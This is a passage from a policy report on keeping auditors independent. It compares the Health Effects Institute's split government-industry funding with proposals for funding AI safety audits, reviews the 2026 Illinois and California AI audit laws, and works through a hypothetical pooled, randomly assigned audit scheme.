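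The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and conservative activists sued the university and its researchers. Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers. Stamos left his post that November. By June 2024 most of the team had left too, including the research director, Renée DiResta, whose contract Stanford did not renew. Stanford denied dismantling the observatory, and kept its work on child safety, a journal and a conference. It said the founding grants were running out and that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the cuts, and the two causes are connected, since a donor may hesitate to support a group whose next report could bring another subpoena.

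Most of the observatory's researchers were already gone when the Supreme Court ruled later that month in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a related case against the federal government. The Court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had pushed platforms into censorship. But the majority wrote that many of the lower court's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous."

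Its partner at the University of Washington faced similar accusations and went on studying election rumours, so such pressure does not always end a group's work. Whether the work continues depends largely on whether the host keeps paying for lawyers and staff. The Midas Project has no university behind it, and could run out of money answering questions about its donors even if it answered every one truthfully.

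## Paying auditors through a neutral body: the Health Effects Institute and the plans for AI

A monitor whose donors share one opinion will attract suspicion, however honest its staff are. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, gets its money from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry, which often want opposite answers. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI auditors, but the first state laws on AI audits let companies pay their own auditors.

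### Two payers with opposite interests

According to its own slides, the Health Effects Institute grew out of talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the EPA and company executives, who wanted science they could trust. It opened in 1980. *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (Heierbacher, 2010) reports that the EPA and the industry each provide half of its core funds.

The sponsors' only say is in choosing the board, which the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on. The board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. One committee chooses studies by open competition and the other reviews the results, so nobody reviews a study they picked. The institute publishes every result with the reviewers' commentary. A sponsor that disliked a finding would have to get the other side to agree to a new board, then wait for that board to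 change the committees.

This arrangement largely answers Pelopidas's objection that extra donors can hide a conflict of interest without reducing it. Ten arms companies funding a think tank would mostly want the same thing, but carmakers would welcome a low estimate of the harm from exhaust, and a regulator defending a strict limit would welcome a high one. A study that leaned either way would therefore anger one side. The two sides could still agree to avoid a subject that embarrassed both.

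The institute was independent but slow to complete its projects. When GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed it in 1986, the institute had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million but had completed only four, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*.

### Rechecking two disputed studies

The institute's best-known test came from two studies of fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed more than 8,000 adults in six cities for up to 16 years reported that people in the more polluted cities died earlier. Two years later, an American Cancer Society study of about 550,000 adults also linked fine particles to deaths (edie's *New study confirms health risks from smaller particulates* gives the size of both studies). The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first national limits on fine particles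 in 1997.

Industry groups faced large costs from the new limits. They objected that other differences between the cities might explain the deaths, and that the researchers had not released the underlying records, which had been collected under promises of confidentiality. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2005) recall in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I* that the EPA, industry and nongovernmental organisations all called for an independent check. The institute could arrange one because both sides trusted it, and its team could examine the records without making them public.

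The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* describes the two stages of the work by the team, led by Daniel Krewski. The team first audited a sample of the original data and recalculated the published results. It then tried other statistical models to see whether the link held under different assumptions about factors such as income, climate and other pollutants.

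| Extra deaths in the most polluted city compared with the least | Original study | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% |

The second stage largely confirmed the link too, although the risk was lower among better-educated people and sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths. The critics were therefore right that fine particles might not be the only pollutant to blame, but the team had found no serious fault in the original work.

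The EPA kept its limits, and they survived an industry lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court in 2001, though that case was mainly about the agency's legal powers. A follow-up of the Cancer Society study, which covered 18 years and 116 cities according to DieselNet, again found a link. But the recheck did not end the political dispute. In August 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind both original studies. Some opponents wanted to check the data themselves, and others would probably have opposed the limits no matter who had checked the data.

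### Where the institute is vulnerable

The institute's sponsors can still influence which questions it studies. Its affiliate HEI Energy studies oil and gas development with money from the EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and the Hillman Foundation, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*. The sponsors cannot select, oversee or evaluate studies, but they contribute to the five-year plan that sets HEI Energy's direction. An oil company could therefore argue for studying one hazard before another without interfering with any study's results.

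The balance also depends on both payers continuing to contribute. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year, and the agency supported the plan for the following five years. In August 2025 the Health Effects Institute (2025) still described itself as jointly funded by government and industry. If the EPA withdrew, the institute would lose about half its core income, and its critics could fairly call what remained an industry research fund. A new administration can withdraw funding quickly, as the Yale lab's experience shows.

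An AI auditor would also have a harder job than the institute. Research on fine particles affects all carmakers in roughly the same way, but an audit can embarrass one AI company without embarrassing its rivals, so that company has much more reason to fight the auditor.

### A fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so its contribution would rise automatically with that spending. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

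An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set standards for assessors and rotate them after a fixed period to keep them from growing too close to a company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there.

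They argue that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support a large field of assessors. METR's $71 million in new commitments suggests that they underestimated how much donors can provide, but MacArthur's departure from nuclear policy supports their worry about how long donors' support will last.

Their plan has a weakness that the Health Effects Institute avoids. They want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Philanthropists could add to the fund, but no public body would have to provide half the money or approve the board. Contributions would also be voluntary, so a company could leave after a bad report.

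### Four levels of audit

A fund would also need to decide how thorough its audits should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, meaning how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
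|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own account | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Mostly evidence the auditor gathers over months | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous access to all the company's activities | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks designed to withstand a determined cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

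Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all the most capable AI systems, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

Their rules on independence get stricter at each level. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and the rest of the team should disclose any they own. People should wait out a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Auditors should disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for the most convenient contract. The rule on shares applies to auditors, not to donors in their field, so it would not cover Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic.

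Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about payment. They allow a company to pay for its own audit at the levels auditors can reach now, and require the money to come from someone else only from the third level up, which nobody can yet provide. They discuss payment by insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Gujarat's pollution experiment is a rare source of such evidence, though it tested payment from a pool only as part of a package of changes. They want urgent research on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

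The paper's 48 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch, all of which could get work from a growing market for audits. That interest is a reason to examine the case for more auditing closely, but it makes the proposed limits on auditors more credible, since those limits would make the authors' own work harder.

### Who hires the auditor under the new laws

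Illinois is the first state to require such audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Under the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a company that develops very large models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

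The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits linking the fee to the result and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. It has no rule on when a developer can dismiss an auditor or on rotating auditors. An auditor that finds fault will still be paid that year, but the developer may not hire it again the next year. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, though it required rotation.

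The Illinois audit is also limited to checking whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, chiefly that it publish a safety framework and follow it. Since the company writes the framework, it could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak one.

The company must give the auditor whatever materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company then has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions. Unlike bank regulators, state officials have a right only to the redacted version.

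California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must by 2028 set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," and it can suspend or end a designation over a conflict of interest. No company has to hire one. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state will therefore decide who is qualified, but a company can choose its own assessor from those designated and switch to another next time.

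A company has some reason to get an audit voluntarily. If somebody sues over harm caused by its AI, the court can consider an audit done to the state's standards, although the audit does not decide the case. An early draft would have made certification a defence to liability. Dropping that provision was wise, because it would have given companies a much stronger reason to find a lenient auditor.

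AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell audits of compliance with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes no fund for paying auditors and no system for assigning them, so it offers no alternative to payment by the party being audited.

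The rule on changing jobs also seems to have weakened. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor hoping for a job at an AI company could wait to apply until the report was finished, but would still have a reason to soften any criticism while writing it.

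Companies choose and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, but Congress could change this. Illinois will let companies follow a federal law instead if it requires substantially equivalent audits, though that law could also let companies choose and pay their auditors.

### A pool with invented numbers

Suppose five developers together spend $100 billion a year on AI, and the law requires each to pay 0.05% of its spending into a pool. That raises $50 million a year. The largest developer spends $40 billion and pays $20 million, while the smallest spends $2 billion and pays $1 million. A public body runs the pool, and its board needs the approval of both the government and the developers.

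| What the pool buys | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five main audits at $5 million each | $25 million |
| Computing for tests | $10 million |
| Repeat checks | $5 million |
| Administration | $3 million |
| Reserve | $7 million |

Eight audit firms qualify. For each developer, the pool removes any firm with a conflict of interest and draws one of the others at random. The developer cannot refuse the firm, dismiss it, or penalize it for a harsh report. Such a report also doesn't change the firm's chance of being drawn next year.

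Each firm checks 50 of the developer's safety claims. A second firm then repeats ten of these checks, chosen at random and not disclosed to the first firm in advance. If the first firm wrongly passed five claims, there is about a 69% chance that the second will recheck at least one of them. If it wrongly passed only one, the chance falls to 20%. That one claim might be the most important, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so the pool should always repeat the few checks that matter most.

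Repeat checks would be harder to interpret than they were in Gujarat, where two readings from the same chimney should have roughly agreed. Two competent testers may get different results from the same AI model because one found a better way to draw out an ability, so a third firm would have to examine serious disagreements before the pool cut anyone's pay. With only five audits a year, far fewer than in Gujarat, it could also take many years to tell a lenient firm from one that happened to be assigned careful developers.

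The Illinois law seems to allow a voluntary version of the pool. Under the law, a developer must retain an auditor and "may" pay it, so companies could agree to retain whichever firm the pool assigned. But a company that expected a bad report could withdraw from the agreement.

### Objections to the pool

The example assumes eight interchangeable firms, which the field may not have. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in AI safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time. A random draw could send a specialist in deception, such as Apollo, to judge a biological risk. The pool could draw a lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists, but some subjects might have only one credible choice. Strict rules on auditors' shareholdings and past jobs would shrink the field further. Brundage and colleagues suggest using people who recently worked at AI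 companies for narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor with no such ties. This seems a reasonable compromise if the audit report names those people.

Companies will also object to showing their secrets to an outside auditor, particularly one who may audit a competitor next year. Lawyers handle this problem in company mergers with "clean teams," whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and restrict the notes they take. These measures protect secrets, but they could also prevent a second firm from reconstructing the first firm's audit. A pool that relied on repeat checks would have to keep the first auditor's evidence somewhere secure, outside the developer's control.

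The most serious objection is that companies could capture the pool of auditors. A company that can no longer choose its auditor has more reason to influence the people who decide which firms qualify. If those people exclude the toughest firms, random assignment among the rest will look fair but achieve little. One pool with one approved method could also narrow the range of methods in use, as the funder does in Holman and Bruner's model. The institute's divided board and separate committees are a partial defence. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors," modelled on the body that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. For either defence to work, neither the companies nor the safety-focused donors could be allowed to choose the members alone.

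Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of the revenue threshold in the Illinois law. But the fee is only part of the expense. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A pool would have to pay for such access, or the company under investigation would still be subsidizing its investigator.

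The state would have costs too. Officials estimated that an earlier version of California's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), and a pool would have to do much more than keep a register. A levy could cover this without much hardship for big developers. But a full audit could cost a start-up below the Illinois threshold more than its product earns, so a pool would need either a similar exemption or a cheaper audit paid for by the larger companies.
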